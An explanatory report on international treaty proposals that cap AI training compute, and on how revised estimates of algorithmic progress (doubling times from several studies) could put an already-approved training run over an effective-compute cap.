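# Revising effective-compute estimates after AI training runs have been approved

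## How a cap on training compute comes to depend on an estimate

Training an AI model means adjusting the numbers inside it, often many billions of them, until the model does well on a large body of examples. The usual measure of a training run's size is the total amount of arithmetic this takes, commonly called "training compute". Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) instead measures the speed of a chip or a data centre.

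Several proposals for international agreements on AI would put a legal limit on training compute. The concern is that runs beyond some size could produce systems that nobody can control, so the proposals would forbid such runs or allow them only with permission. But developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, so a fixed limit permits increasingly capable systems. A treaty that lowers its limit to keep pace must rely on an estimate of how fast training methods are improving, and researchers revise such estimates after publishing them. A run that the authorities approved under one estimate may then exceed the limit under the next. No licensing regime of this kind appears to be in force, and hardly anyone has written about what should happen when a revised estimate puts an approved run over the limit.

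### Why a fixed limit loosens

The case for limiting compute rather than capability is mostly practical. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would rather limit training by what the finished system can do, but concede that nobody can confidently predict this beforehand. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, add that tests for dangerous capabilities miss the kinds of failure that no one has thought of yet. Compute is used as a proxy for both capability and the risk of unforeseen failures because a developer can estimate it before the run starts and an inspector can check it.

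Algorithmic progress makes training compute an unreliable stand-in for capability, because better training methods let a model reach the same performance with fewer FLOP. Scher and colleagues assume a threefold gain each year, a figure from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and others, though estimates differ a good deal. At that rate, a model that takes 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP today, roughly what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took, would take only 10²⁴ in about fifteen months. A law with a fixed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would forbid that model in the first year and permit it in the second, although it would be just as capable.

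Effective compute is the FLOP used in a training run multiplied by the efficiency gained since a base date. If efficiency triples each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP comes to 3 × 10²⁴ in effective compute one year after the base date, 9 × 10²⁴ after two years and 2.7 × 10²⁵ after three. So the effective compute allowed under a fixed limit on actual FLOP would triple every year. Scher and colleagues accept that this will happen to their own threshold even before it takes effect, and that by the time states have signed anything, models trained at the permitted scale will be more capable than models of that scale today, perhaps much more.

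Even the raw count of operations needs a definition. Scher and colleagues use either the number of operations performed or the equivalent number in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher, so that switching to a coarser format does not lower the count. They also count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training. Aguirre's total in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) is broader, including the computation used to prepare the data and, where a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, the computation used to train the larger model. If the larger model's training is left out, the small model appears far more efficient, but under Aguirre's rule most of that gain presumably disappears. An efficiency figure is therefore inconsistent with a limit that uses different counting rules.

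### The cap as a formula

To hold effective compute constant, a treaty can fix a ceiling on it and work backwards to the actual FLOP that a developer may use. The ceiling is the fixed limit on effective compute, stated in FLOP at base-date efficiency. The cap is the limit in actual FLOP at a given date. With A for the efficiency gain since the base date:

```
cap = ceiling / A
A   = 2^(months elapsed / doubling time)
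```

The doubling time is the number of months it takes for training efficiency to double, which halves the FLOP needed for a given performance. It is the only term in the formula that somebody has to estimate, since the others are all choices or calendar dates.

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from any treaty. An authority sets a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP on effective compute and publishes a doubling time of 8 months for efficiency. After 24 months, efficiency has doubled three times, so A = 2³ = 8 and the cap on training compute is 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer asks to train a model with 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of effective compute, just under the ceiling, so the authority grants its approval, which is permission to carry out this particular run (the "example run").

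The example run passes with 4 per cent to spare. That margin may be enough for a developer who can count operations well, but it leaves little room for error in the estimated doubling time. A doubling time of 8 months means a gain of about 2.8 times a year. Scher and colleagues use a threefold annual gain, which corresponds to a doubling time of about 7.6 months. With that figure, A after two years is 9, the cap is 1.11 × 10²⁴, and the example run is 8 per cent over it. The run exactly meets the cap at a doubling time of about 7.85 months, so shortening the 8-month estimate by five days is enough to make the run unlawful.

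The gap also widens with time, because the doubling time is in the exponent. An 8-month doubling time gives a cap about 12 per cent higher than a threefold yearly gain does after two years, and about 27 per cent higher after four. If a treaty kept one base date for decades, a small disagreement about the rate would keep compounding.

A more serious problem is that the formula assumes steady progress. Scher and colleagues point to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. According to the same 2024 study, the transformer cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. If a similar advance arrived in month 24 of the example, the cap that matched the true state of the art would drop from 1.25 × 10²⁴ to about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The authority would probably learn this only later, as results came in, and would then have to change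 its figure for a date already past. Such a change is a revision, as distinct from a new figure for a new date.

### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that argues for halting work on superintelligence, and published it in November 2025. It is useful here because it sets out, article by article, who approves a run, who can stop one and who can change the numbers. Scher and colleagues describe those numbers as best guesses.

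The draft sets two main thresholds. It prohibits training above the Strict Threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval for training between that and the Monitored Threshold of 10²² FLOP. Training below 10²² FLOP needs no approval. Sixteen H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) would reach the lower threshold in about a week and the upper one in about two years. The example run exceeds the Strict Threshold, so it would be illegal under the draft as it stands, but the draft's procedure can still be applied to it.

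Under that procedure, before training starts, the state concerned must report the run to the Coalition Technical Body, an international agency that the draft would create, and provide the training code, access to the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. On-site inspectors from the United States and China must each approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse or demand changes. The inspectors also check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. During the run, the technical body may monitor training and ask for copies of the partly trained model. If monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour, the technical body can pause that run, or a whole class of runs, until it considers it safe to continue.

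The same body can change the thresholds. It tests models that developers have trained within the limits, partly to learn whether the limits need changing. Its Director-General proposes changes to the Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can change a FLOP threshold immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Each Council member has a veto, so either country could force a lowered threshold back to its previous level, whatever the evidence for lowering it.

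The draft has a rule for further training of models that predate the agreement, but none of its fifteen articles deals with a run that inspectors approved before a threshold changed. The power to pause does not obviously cover this case either. The model's behaviour in training triggers that power, and a new estimate of how efficient training methods are in general is not evidence about that behaviour.

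A clause on halting comes closer. A state that discovers a run "above the designated thresholds" must report it and halt it if it is still going, and the run may resume only with the technical body's approval. Suppose the Director-General lowers the Strict Threshold from 10²⁴ to 8 × 10²³ FLOP while an approved run of 9 × 10²³ is under way. Read literally, the clause now covers that run. But "discovers" is an odd word for a run that already has inspectors on site, and the clause reads more naturally as aimed at hidden or undeclared training. Both readings seem open. Oddly, under the literal reading, the developer would still need fresh permission to restart the run even if the emergency change lapsed after thirty days and the run was back under the threshold.

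The more chips a developer has, the sooner a run finishes and the less likely it is that the threshold will change midway through. At the chip speeds that Scher and colleagues assume, a cluster of 1,000 H100s would finish the example run in two weeks, and a cluster of 100 would take about 140 days. Most changes of threshold would come after the shorter run had finished, when the halting clause imposes only a duty to report.

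Scher and colleagues may not have thought the gap important, because their draft deals with algorithmic progress mainly by prohibiting research that would make training much more efficient. If the prohibition worked, A would stay close to 1 and the thresholds would seldom need to move. But they expect some progress that no one can effectively stop, and they set the Strict Threshold a little below the scale of leading models of August 2025 partly as a buffer against it.

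### How other proposals set and move their thresholds

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements. Four of the eight name a threshold and the rest leave it open. Three of the four are these:

| Proposal | Prohibited above | Registration or approval above | Who would move the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | Technical body, subject to a US or Chinese veto |
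| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none given | Expert panel and regulators |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | International agency |

The fourth, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and others, has the same two figures as Aguirre in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison. The 10²⁵ listed for Al Ramiah and colleagues is less firm than it appears in the table, because their paper mentions it as an example of the figures that regulatory proposals cite. However, Koopmanschap co-wrote both that paper and the comparison, and presumably knows what was meant.

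The prohibition thresholds differ by up to a factor of a thousand, which is more than six and a half years of algorithmic progress at an 8-month doubling time. A 12 per cent dispute about efficiency is small by comparison, so people who want a cap disagree far more about where danger begins than about how fast methods improve. The smaller dispute still matters once a treaty has fixed its ceiling, because a small difference in the estimate can decide whether a developer's run is over the cap.

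Al Ramiah and colleagues say the most about how to adjust the threshold. Their simplest suggestion is to convene an expert panel at regular intervals and let regulators change thresholds quickly, as the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission do. They recognize that the panel would still need a way to choose a new number. So they propose running a broad set of capability tests and adjusting the threshold whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. This is close to measuring A directly, case by case. They reject capability tests as the trigger for a pause because tests miss unknown dangers, but they consider tests good enough to calibrate a compute threshold. They leave the choice of tests to further research and want a substantial safety margin until the science of testing improves.

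Aguirre's scheme is looser. In his example of how a limit could work, the international agency sets it in discussion with the signatory states, which then give it force in their own laws. The agency may later lower the limit to offset better algorithms, or raise it if that proves safe. Aguirre notes that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition has fallen by a factor of 2.5 a year, and that if the most capable systems followed the same path, a compute limit would not stay useful for very long.

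Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a cap cannot keep falling indefinitely as efficiency improves, because a lower cap can be broken with a smaller data centre, and small data centres are hard to find. They judge that facilities of around 10,000 H100s are mostly detectable if no one is trying to hide them, and that detection gets much worse below that size. They acknowledge that this figure relies on one open-source analysis of satellite images, and intelligence agencies may do better. Still, an authority that learns that A is higher than it thought ought to lower the cap, and the lower cap would be harder to enforce.

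All of these thresholds are in raw FLOP, so an operation counts the same whatever method it is used for. Each threshold stays fixed until some body changes it. That body may respond to evidence about algorithmic progress, but it does not have to. Under an explicit effective-compute formula, a new estimate of algorithmic progress changes the cap without a separate decision.

That step has some advantages. Developers could work out next year's cap in advance, provided the doubling time held. Neither Washington nor Beijing could keep an outdated limit in place by doing nothing, as either could under the MIRI draft. But any error in the estimate would carry over into the cap. An expert panel can lower a raw threshold without implying that the old number was wrong for its time. When researchers revise A for month 24 from 8 to 9, however, the formula gives a different cap for month 24 itself, the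 month in which the authority approved the example run.

A treaty with such a formula would have to specify whether the cap is set by the figure in print when the developer applied or by the best one available since. It would also have to specify what happens to a run like the example run if the figure is revised when the developer is halfway through training, or has already finished and released the model. Developers would want to know how far they can rely on an approval before committing money and chips to a run, and states would want to know the same before trusting one another's permits.

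## How far the estimates of algorithmic progress have moved

A difference of a few days in the doubling time determines whether the example run is lawful, and no published estimate is nearly that precise. The 8-month figure and the threefold yearly gain in the MIRI draft both come from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Epoch, a group that tracks trends in AI. Most of the paper's numbers changed between two versions, and other researchers' estimates of the yearly gain have since ranged from about 1.3-fold to 60-fold.

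### From 231 models to a doubling time

Ho and colleagues studied how much less computation a newer language model needs to match an older one. Retraining hundreds of models would have cost too much, so they worked mostly from published results. They gathered more than 400 models from about 200 papers, each tested on one of three standard bodies of English text, two from Wikipedia and a third called the Penn Treebank. The tests measured each model's loss, which is lower the more probability the model gives to the word that comes next. Their method also needs each model's publication date, number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and amount of training text. They had all of this for about 231 models, dating from 2012 to 2023. They then kept at most three models per paper, which removed around 50 of these.

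Their starting point was a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text in its training. They took one that Jordan Hoffmann and others published in 2022:

```
L = E + a / N^α + b / D^β
```

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. E is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and its training data became. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows.

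The equation has no place for better methods, so Ho and colleagues added one. They assumed that a model from year Y performs as if it had more parameters and more data than it really has, by factors that grow exponentially from a reference year Y₀:

```
effective N = N × exp(g_N × (Y − Y₀))
effective D = D × exp(g_D × (Y − Y₀))
```

They replaced N and D in the scaling law with these effective quantities and fitted the constants so that the predicted losses were as close as possible to the reported ones. They left out E because their data were too noisy to estimate it precisely, and they let a and b differ between the three test collections.

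Training a model takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOP, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the two growth rates:

```
doubling time = ln 2 / (g_N + g_D)
```

g_D is the rate at which the data term of the loss shrinks each year for a fixed amount of data, divided by β. The fit estimates both, and the preprint's central values are 0.036 and 0.040, so g_D is 0.9 a year. The same calculation for parameters gives only about 0.06. Together, these rates imply a doubling time of about 8.7 months, close to the median of 8.4 months that Ho and colleagues report. Nearly all the progress the method detects is therefore a saving in data, and Ho and colleagues cannot tell how much of it comes from better algorithms and how much from better text.

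To test how firm their estimate was, the researchers repeated the fit on 100 random resamples of the data and reported the median with an interval that leaves out the most extreme results. They also tried about 90 versions of the equation, scoring each by hiding one model at a time and predicting its loss from the rest. Their preferred version explained about 91 per cent of the variation in the hidden losses.

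The result is an average over a decade. Ho and colleagues warn that their method cannot give reliable figures for short periods, which is a problem for a treaty that needs the gain over the last 24 months. They tested whether progress had sped up after the start of each year from 2016 to 2020 and found a large difference only for 2017, but they add that they could easily have missed a smaller change with their data.

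### The preprint and the conference paper

The figures above come from a preprint, a paper that its authors post before a journal or conference has accepted it. A revised version, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models*, appeared in the proceedings of NeurIPS, one of the main conferences in machine learning. Both abstracts report that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every 8 months. Most of the numbers behind that statement changed:

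| Quantity | Preprint | NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 8 months (95%: 5 to 14) | 8 months (90%: 2 to 22) |
| Preferred equation | 8.4 months (95%: 4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 months (90%: 3.3 to 11.3) |
| Several equations together | 7.8 months (95%: 1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 months (90%: 1.7 to 22.5) |
| Gain from the transformer | 7.2-fold (95%: 3.3 to 45.7) | 9.6-fold (90%: 4.3 to 34.5) |
| Direct comparison of models | 6 to 15 months | 11 to 17 months |

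The preferred estimate of the doubling time fell from 8.4 months in the preprint to 6.1 in the later version, which raises the yearly gain from 2.7-fold to 3.9-fold. A reader who compared only the abstracts would miss this change and overestimate the growth in uncertainty, because the preprint's rounded interval of 5 to 14 months is for the preferred equation, while the later 2 to 22 is for several equations together. The intervals did widen, but by less than the abstracts suggest. In a footnote, Ho and colleagues give 2.4 to 14.8 months for the preferred equation and 0.9 to 24.6 for several together, evidently at the 95 per cent level so that readers can compare them with the preprint.

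The main text of the NeurIPS version labels the range of 1.7 to 22.5 months a 95 per cent interval, but an appendix labels it 90 per cent. The appendix is almost certainly right, because it matches the abstract and the footnote gives a wider range for 95 per cent. A chart of the main results has a more serious error. Its labels give 7.5 months as the median for the preferred equation and 6.1 months as the median for several equations together, the reverse of the text. The footnote and the appendices match the text, so someone presumably swapped the chart's labels. An official who took the preferred figure from the chart would set the cap in the example at 1.09 × 10²⁴ FLOP, instead of the 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP implied by the text.

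Ho and colleagues attribute the changes to two revisions: they rechecked their data and corrected errors, and they changed how they combine equations. In the preprint they pooled the ten best-scoring pairs of equation and tuning setting, so one equation could count several times. In the new version each equation counts once, with its best setting. This second revision cannot affect the estimate from the preferred equation, which involves no pooling, so the corrected data must account for most of its drop from 8.4 months to 6.1. Estimates from other variants of the preferred equation also fell, from 8.0 months to 5.5 for the one that allows for differences in vocabulary and from 8.1 to 4.5 for the one that allows for similarities between models from the same paper.

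In the published constants, the yearly shrinkage of the data term rose only from 0.036 to 0.038, but β fell from 0.040 to 0.030. With a lower β, it takes more extra data to lower the loss by a given amount, so the same yearly improvement counts as a larger saving. This shift of 0.01 in one exponent accounts for most of the difference between a cap of 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and one less than half as high. The 90 per cent interval for β in the new version is 0.020 to 0.050.

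Ho and colleagues point out that the corrections changed their results by much less than the uncertainty they had already reported. That is true and statistically reassuring, but it would be less reassuring to the developer in the example, whose run is 13 per cent under the cap using the 8.4-month estimate and more than 80 per cent over it using the 6.1-month estimate.

Some of the supporting evidence also became weaker. As a rough check, Ho and colleagues picked a well-known model, found later models with about the same loss, and measured how quickly the compute had fallen. In the preprint they did this for three models and got halving times of 5.9, 6.9 and 14.9 months. In the NeurIPS version they did it for two and got 11.7 and 16.6 months, both outside the 90 per cent interval of their preferred equation. Their main estimate of the halving time had meanwhile fallen from 8.4 months to 6.1.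 They do not rely on the check, since few models qualify and the result depends on the starting model, but the disagreement is a reason not to consider the 6.1-month estimate better merely because it is newer.

They also tested other ways of counting the training data, such as counting a text again each time the model trains on it. In the preprint, the medians ranged from 3.5 to 9.2 months, and they concluded that their results were robust to the choice of method. In the new version, the medians range from 1.7 to 6.1 months, they call the estimates highly noisy, and they found no statistically significant progress with one way of counting.

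If an advance as large as the transformer arrived in month 24 of the example, the new figure of 9.6 would put the cap at about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP instead of 1.7 × 10²³. The estimated total gain from 2014 to 2023 is about 22,000-fold in both versions, even though it should follow from the doubling times, which changed. Ho and colleagues treat that total with caution because they did not observe a gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data.

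### Savings that grow with the size of the run

Most of the models in these data were small by current standards. About 80 per cent of those with a known training compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, and the example run uses 120 times the upper figure. An estimate from small models carries over to treaty-sized runs only if a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and found that it failed for the most important advance of the period. Neil Thompson of MIT is an author of both this study and the original one.

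The researchers undid one improvement at a time in a small modern transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the changes were worth less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gave a predicted 21.7-fold saving over the LSTM, the network design that the transformer displaced, but the measured saving was 7.9-fold. Even with generous allowances for improvements they could not test, the total at small scale stayed under 100-fold, far below the estimate of 22,000-fold.

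They then trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and found that the gap widened as compute increased. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating this trend to 2023 training budgets, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, gives the transformer a 352-fold advantage. A 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data, which also matters more in larger runs, contributes a further factor of 3.7, and all other changes contribute a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a total gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year.

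Gundlach and colleagues describe this as 6.5 times smaller than the earlier total of 22,000. The gap is larger than that, because Ho and colleagues counted from 2014. At their rate of 2.83-fold a year, the total for all eleven years would be about 93,000.

The weakness of this work is that Gundlach and colleagues trained very small models and extended their trend lines by several orders of magnitude. They acknowledge that the totals could be sensitive to the slope for LSTMs, which few researchers have studied at scale. Better tuning of the LSTMs might narrow the gap. The study includes no experiments on training data and no methods from after 2023.

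The paper's figures may also have changed. It first appeared in November 2025, but the current text cites a podcast from September 2026, so it has been revised since. Steven Byrnes read it in early 2026 and thought it accounted for all of the earlier estimate, which the current text clearly does not. Either the figures changed after he read it or he read it loosely.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the cap formula has a deeper problem than an uncertain doubling time, because it divides the ceiling by a single efficiency gain when the gain depends on the size of the run. They estimate that the gain since 2012 may be only about 20-fold for a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP but thousands-fold for one of 10²². The rate also depends on the baseline. In a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, efficiency grows by about 63 per cent a year relative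 to LSTMs but stays at a constant factor of two relative to ordinary transformers. A treaty with a base date in the late 2020s would presumably compare new methods with the transformers of that time, so their figure of 2.1-fold a year would be a poor guide to later gains unless another advance as important as the transformer came along.

Gundlach and colleagues expect regulatory limits on compute to slow algorithmic progress, because they suspect that growth in compute budgets, more than new ideas, produced much of the measured progress. The compute budgets of notable models grew about fourfold a year over the period these studies cover, and a binding cap would stop that growth. An authority that kept using the historical doubling time would then lower its cap faster than efficiency was improving, and would forbid runs that were still under the ceiling on effective compute.

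Byrnes (2026) makes the same objection with a thought experiment in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Developers switch from LSTMs to transformers in 2018, then make no further discoveries but keep building larger models until 2025. If the transformer's advantage is ten times greater at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale, the method of Ho and colleagues would show a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those seven years, even though nobody improved them after the switch. Byrnes guesses that, leaving the transformer aside, changes to the core learning method since 2018 have reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten in total, or about 30 per cent a year.

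Byrnes's guess is based on reading, not measurement, and he writes that he is not remotely an expert on the topic. On 9 February 2026, after comments from readers, he raised it from a factor of 3–5 to a factor of 10. The earlier range had set aside the 2022 correction as well as the transformer. His argument against the 8-month figure depends entirely on Gundlach and colleagues, so it should not count as an independent finding.

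### Faster estimates from recent models

Two studies from December 2025 point the other way. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced loss with performance on benchmarks, which are standard tests of skills such as mathematics and programming. New models soon outgrow any one benchmark, so the researchers, from Epoch and Google DeepMind, combined 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They then related capability to training compute:

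```
capability  = k × ln(FLOP) + q
yearly gain = exp(yearly rise in q / k)
```

The slope k is how much capability extra compute adds when the method stays the same, and q is the quality of the method. Estimating k requires models of different sizes built to the same recipe. Three families had enough data, all from Meta's LLaMA series with four models each, and their average k was 0.168. Among models at the frontier of capability, q rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year, with a range of 1 to 50. Among the models with the highest q at each date, whether or not they were the most capable, the factor was 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

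This result depends almost entirely on k. The LLaMA 2 family alone implies a gain of 4-fold a year, which would put the cap in the example at 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP, while LLaMA 3.1 alone implies 20-fold and a cap of 2.5 × 10²² FLOP. Ho, Denain and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no good reason to drop it. They also assume that the gain is the same at every scale, and acknowledge that they had too little data to check.

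The fastest estimate is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Scher, who also led the work on the draft agreement. He combined Epoch's estimates of training compute for models from 2023 to 2025 with their capability scores from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. For each level of capability, he picked out the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, and drew a line through them over time to get a rate of progress. The average of these rates, with weights he chose by judgement, is 60-fold a year, and the median is 16-fold. Using the average instead of the median therefore changes the yearly gain by a factor of almost four, and the cap after two years by a factor of 14.

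Scher weighs the 60-fold estimate against earlier work and forecasts about 20-fold algorithmic progress over the next year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. He says this is considerably higher than he first thought. A month earlier, the draft agreement had assumed threefold progress a year. After two years, a cap that assumes 20-fold annual progress is 44 times lower than one that assumes threefold.

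### Which of these disagree

Only some of these differences are strictly revisions, where the same people give a new answer to the same question about the same period. The NeurIPS figures clearly are, and so is Byrnes's change from 3–5 to 10. Scher's figure is a new measurement over different years. Many of the numbers would differ even if they were all exactly right, because they measure different things.

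The estimates also differ in which stages of training they cover. Ho and colleagues, in both versions of their 2024 paper, and Gundlach and colleagues cover only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then improve the model with further training, for instance by rewarding correct solutions to problems. Scher includes the gains from these later stages, as does any estimate based on the benchmark scores of finished models, such as that of Ho, Denain and colleagues. Since the MIRI draft counts later stages towards its limit, a pre-training estimate would leave out part of the progress that its threshold has to be adjusted for.

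The estimates also differ in whose progress they describe. Scher measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. This may be much faster than progress in the methods behind the best models, because latecomers can, for example, train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded models trained this way. Catch-up progress seems more relevant to a cap of this kind, because the cap has to track how little compute would match the capability of the base date. Under Aguirre's counting rule, though, much of the saving from using larger models' outputs would disappear.

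Some improvements save money or time without saving any FLOP. Byrnes lists three estimates with similar halving times, of 8, 6 and about 7½ months, and shows that they concern different things. The 8-month figure comes from Ho and colleagues. The 6-month figure comes from a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which Byrnes suspects includes gains from running chips more efficiently. The 7½-month figure is for the cost of using a finished model, not of training one. A regulator could easily mistake the three estimates for independent confirmations of the same rate.

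Byrnes's check on his own account shows how much the estimate can depend on what counts as algorithmic progress. Nanochat, a recent small model, matches GPT-2, a model from 2019, but costs about $73 to train instead of $43,000. He suggests that the 600-fold saving might consist of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 2.5 from better use of that hardware, 5 from better learning methods and 8 from better data. If only learning methods count as algorithmic progress, efficiency doubled about every three years. If data counts as well, it doubled about every 16 months. A limit on capability should count data, because better data also makes models more capable.

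A real acceleration in progress may also explain part of the gap between the older and newer estimates. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that capability at the frontier rose nearly twice as fast after April 2024 as before. But the rise reflects larger budgets as well as better methods, and their test wrongly detected an acceleration in 38 per cent of simulations that had none.

### What each estimate does to the cap

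The following table gives the cap in the example after 24 months under each estimate, for comparison with the run's 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Estimate | Doubling time or yearly gain | Cap at central figure (FLOP) | Cap across stated range (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, preprint abstract | 8 months (5 to 14) | 1.25 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²³ to 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Same, preferred equation | 8.4 months (4.5 to 14.3) | 1.38 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²³ to 3.1 × 10²⁴ |
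| Same, several equations | 7.8 months (1.5 to 17.6) | 1.19 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ to 3.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Ho and colleagues, NeurIPS abstract | 8 months (2 to 22) | 1.25 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 × 10²¹ to 4.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Same, preferred equation | 6.1 months (3.3 to 11.3) | 6.5 × 10²³ | 6.5 × 10²² to 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Same, several equations | 7.5 months (1.7 to 22.5) | 1.09 × 10²⁴ | 5.6 × 10²⁰ to 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | none given |
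| Ho, Denain and colleagues, most capable models | 6-fold (1 to 50) | 2.8 × 10²³ | 4.0 × 10²¹ to 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Same, best methods | 9-fold (3 to 40) | 1.2 × 10²³ | 6.3 × 10²¹ to 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Scher, weighted mean | 60-fold | 2.8 × 10²¹ | none given |
| Same, median | 16-fold | 3.9 × 10²² | none given |
| Same, forecast | 20-fold (2 to 200) | 2.5 × 10²² | 2.5 × 10²⁰ to 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Byrnes, core methods since 2018 | about 1.3-fold | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | none given |

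The central figures alone give caps that differ by a factor of about 2,000, more than the thousandfold spread between the prohibition thresholds in the treaty proposals. Within two years, the choice of efficiency estimate could therefore undo an agreement on where danger begins.

The ranges are also lopsided. Under the interval in the NeurIPS abstract, the cap could be almost four times higher than the central figure or about 500 times lower. Slow progress can raise the cap only as far as the ceiling, but nothing limits how far fast progress can lower it. At the bottom of that interval the cap is 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which sixteen H100s would reach in under two days, and no inspectorate could police runs of that size. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of doubling times as short as the low end of their intervals. It would be odd to base a law on a figure they doubt, but excluding it would require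 a reason beyond the statistics.

None of these rows is clearly the right one for a treaty. The estimates from Ho and colleagues have the most data behind them, but the data end in 2023 and cover only pre-training. Scher's measure is closer to what a cap has to track, but his interval spans a factor of 100 in the yearly gain, and so a factor of 10,000 in the cap for month 24. An authority might reasonably begin with Ho's estimates and later switch to Scher's. With the central figures, that switch would lower the cap for month 24 from 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP to 2.5 × 10²² FLOP, even if nobody had found an error in the original estimate.

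## What counts as a revision

If an authority switched from Ho's estimates to Scher's, it would change its figure for month 24, a date already past, so the change would be a revision. Statisticians use the word the same way. Istat, Italy's statistics office, defines a revision as a change to data it has already published. *Glossary:Revision* (2021), from the EU's statistics office, Eurostat, describes successive releases as different evaluations of "the same phenomenon under study". An update is a new figure for a new date, reflecting improvements in methods since the previous date.

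The two are easy to confuse because either can lower the cap. Suppose in month 24 the authority estimates A at 8 and approves the example run. By month 30 it has concluded that efficiency triples each year, and it publishes a second vintage (a complete set of figures as they stand on one day).

| Published in | A for month 24 | A for month 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Month 24 | 8 | none yet |
| Month 30 | 9 | 15.6 |

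The change from 8 to 9 is a revision, and it lowers the cap for month 24 below the size of the example run. The rise from 9 to 15.6 is an update, and it puts the cap for month 30 at 6.4 × 10²³. The course notes *Topic 4 Revisions Analysis* measure a revision to a level as the later figure minus the earlier one, divided by the later one. Here that is 1/9, or 11 per cent, and the cap for month 24 falls by the same proportion.

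An update is no reason to doubt an approval. With an 8-month doubling time, the cap falls below the example run's 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP about two weeks after the authority approves the run, even if every published figure is correct. The finished model will still be as capable as the authority expected, provided the developer keeps to the methods it declared. The revision from 8 to 9 does cast doubt on the approval, because it means that the run's effective compute was 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP all along, above the ceiling, and that the authority relied on a wrong figure.

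A formula with a single doubling time can also accidentally turn an update into a revision. Suppose A really was 8 in month 24, but efficiency growth then sped up to a doubling every 4 months, so that A reached 22.6 in month 30. The only constant doubling time that gives 22.6 in month 30 is about 6.7 months. Using that doubling time in the formula raises A for month 24 to 12.1 and cuts that month's cap by a third, although the original figure was right. An authority can avoid this by publishing a separate value of A for each date instead of one rate for the whole period.

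### Late data and fuller counts

Eurostat divides revisions into routine, major and unscheduled ones, largely by timing. In its policy on errors, it states that "non-scheduled" refers to when a revision happens and not to its cause. For an approval, the cause matters more because it shows what was wrong with the earlier figure. The four main causes are late data, benchmarking against a fuller count, a change of method or definition, and the correction of an error. The IMF's *Quarterly National Accounts Manual* (2017) gives much the same list.

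Late data are observations about a period that arrive after the first estimate for that period. According to the IMF, statisticians making a first estimate for a quarter may have only two months of data for some series, and they usually fill in the third by extending the trend. The resulting revisions can be large. EdexLive's *US adds jobs in March despite downward revision to Jan-Feb employment data* (2026) reports that the US government revised its monthly jobs figure for January 2026 from a gain of 126,000 to a gain of 160,000, and for February from a loss of 92,000 to a loss of 133,000.

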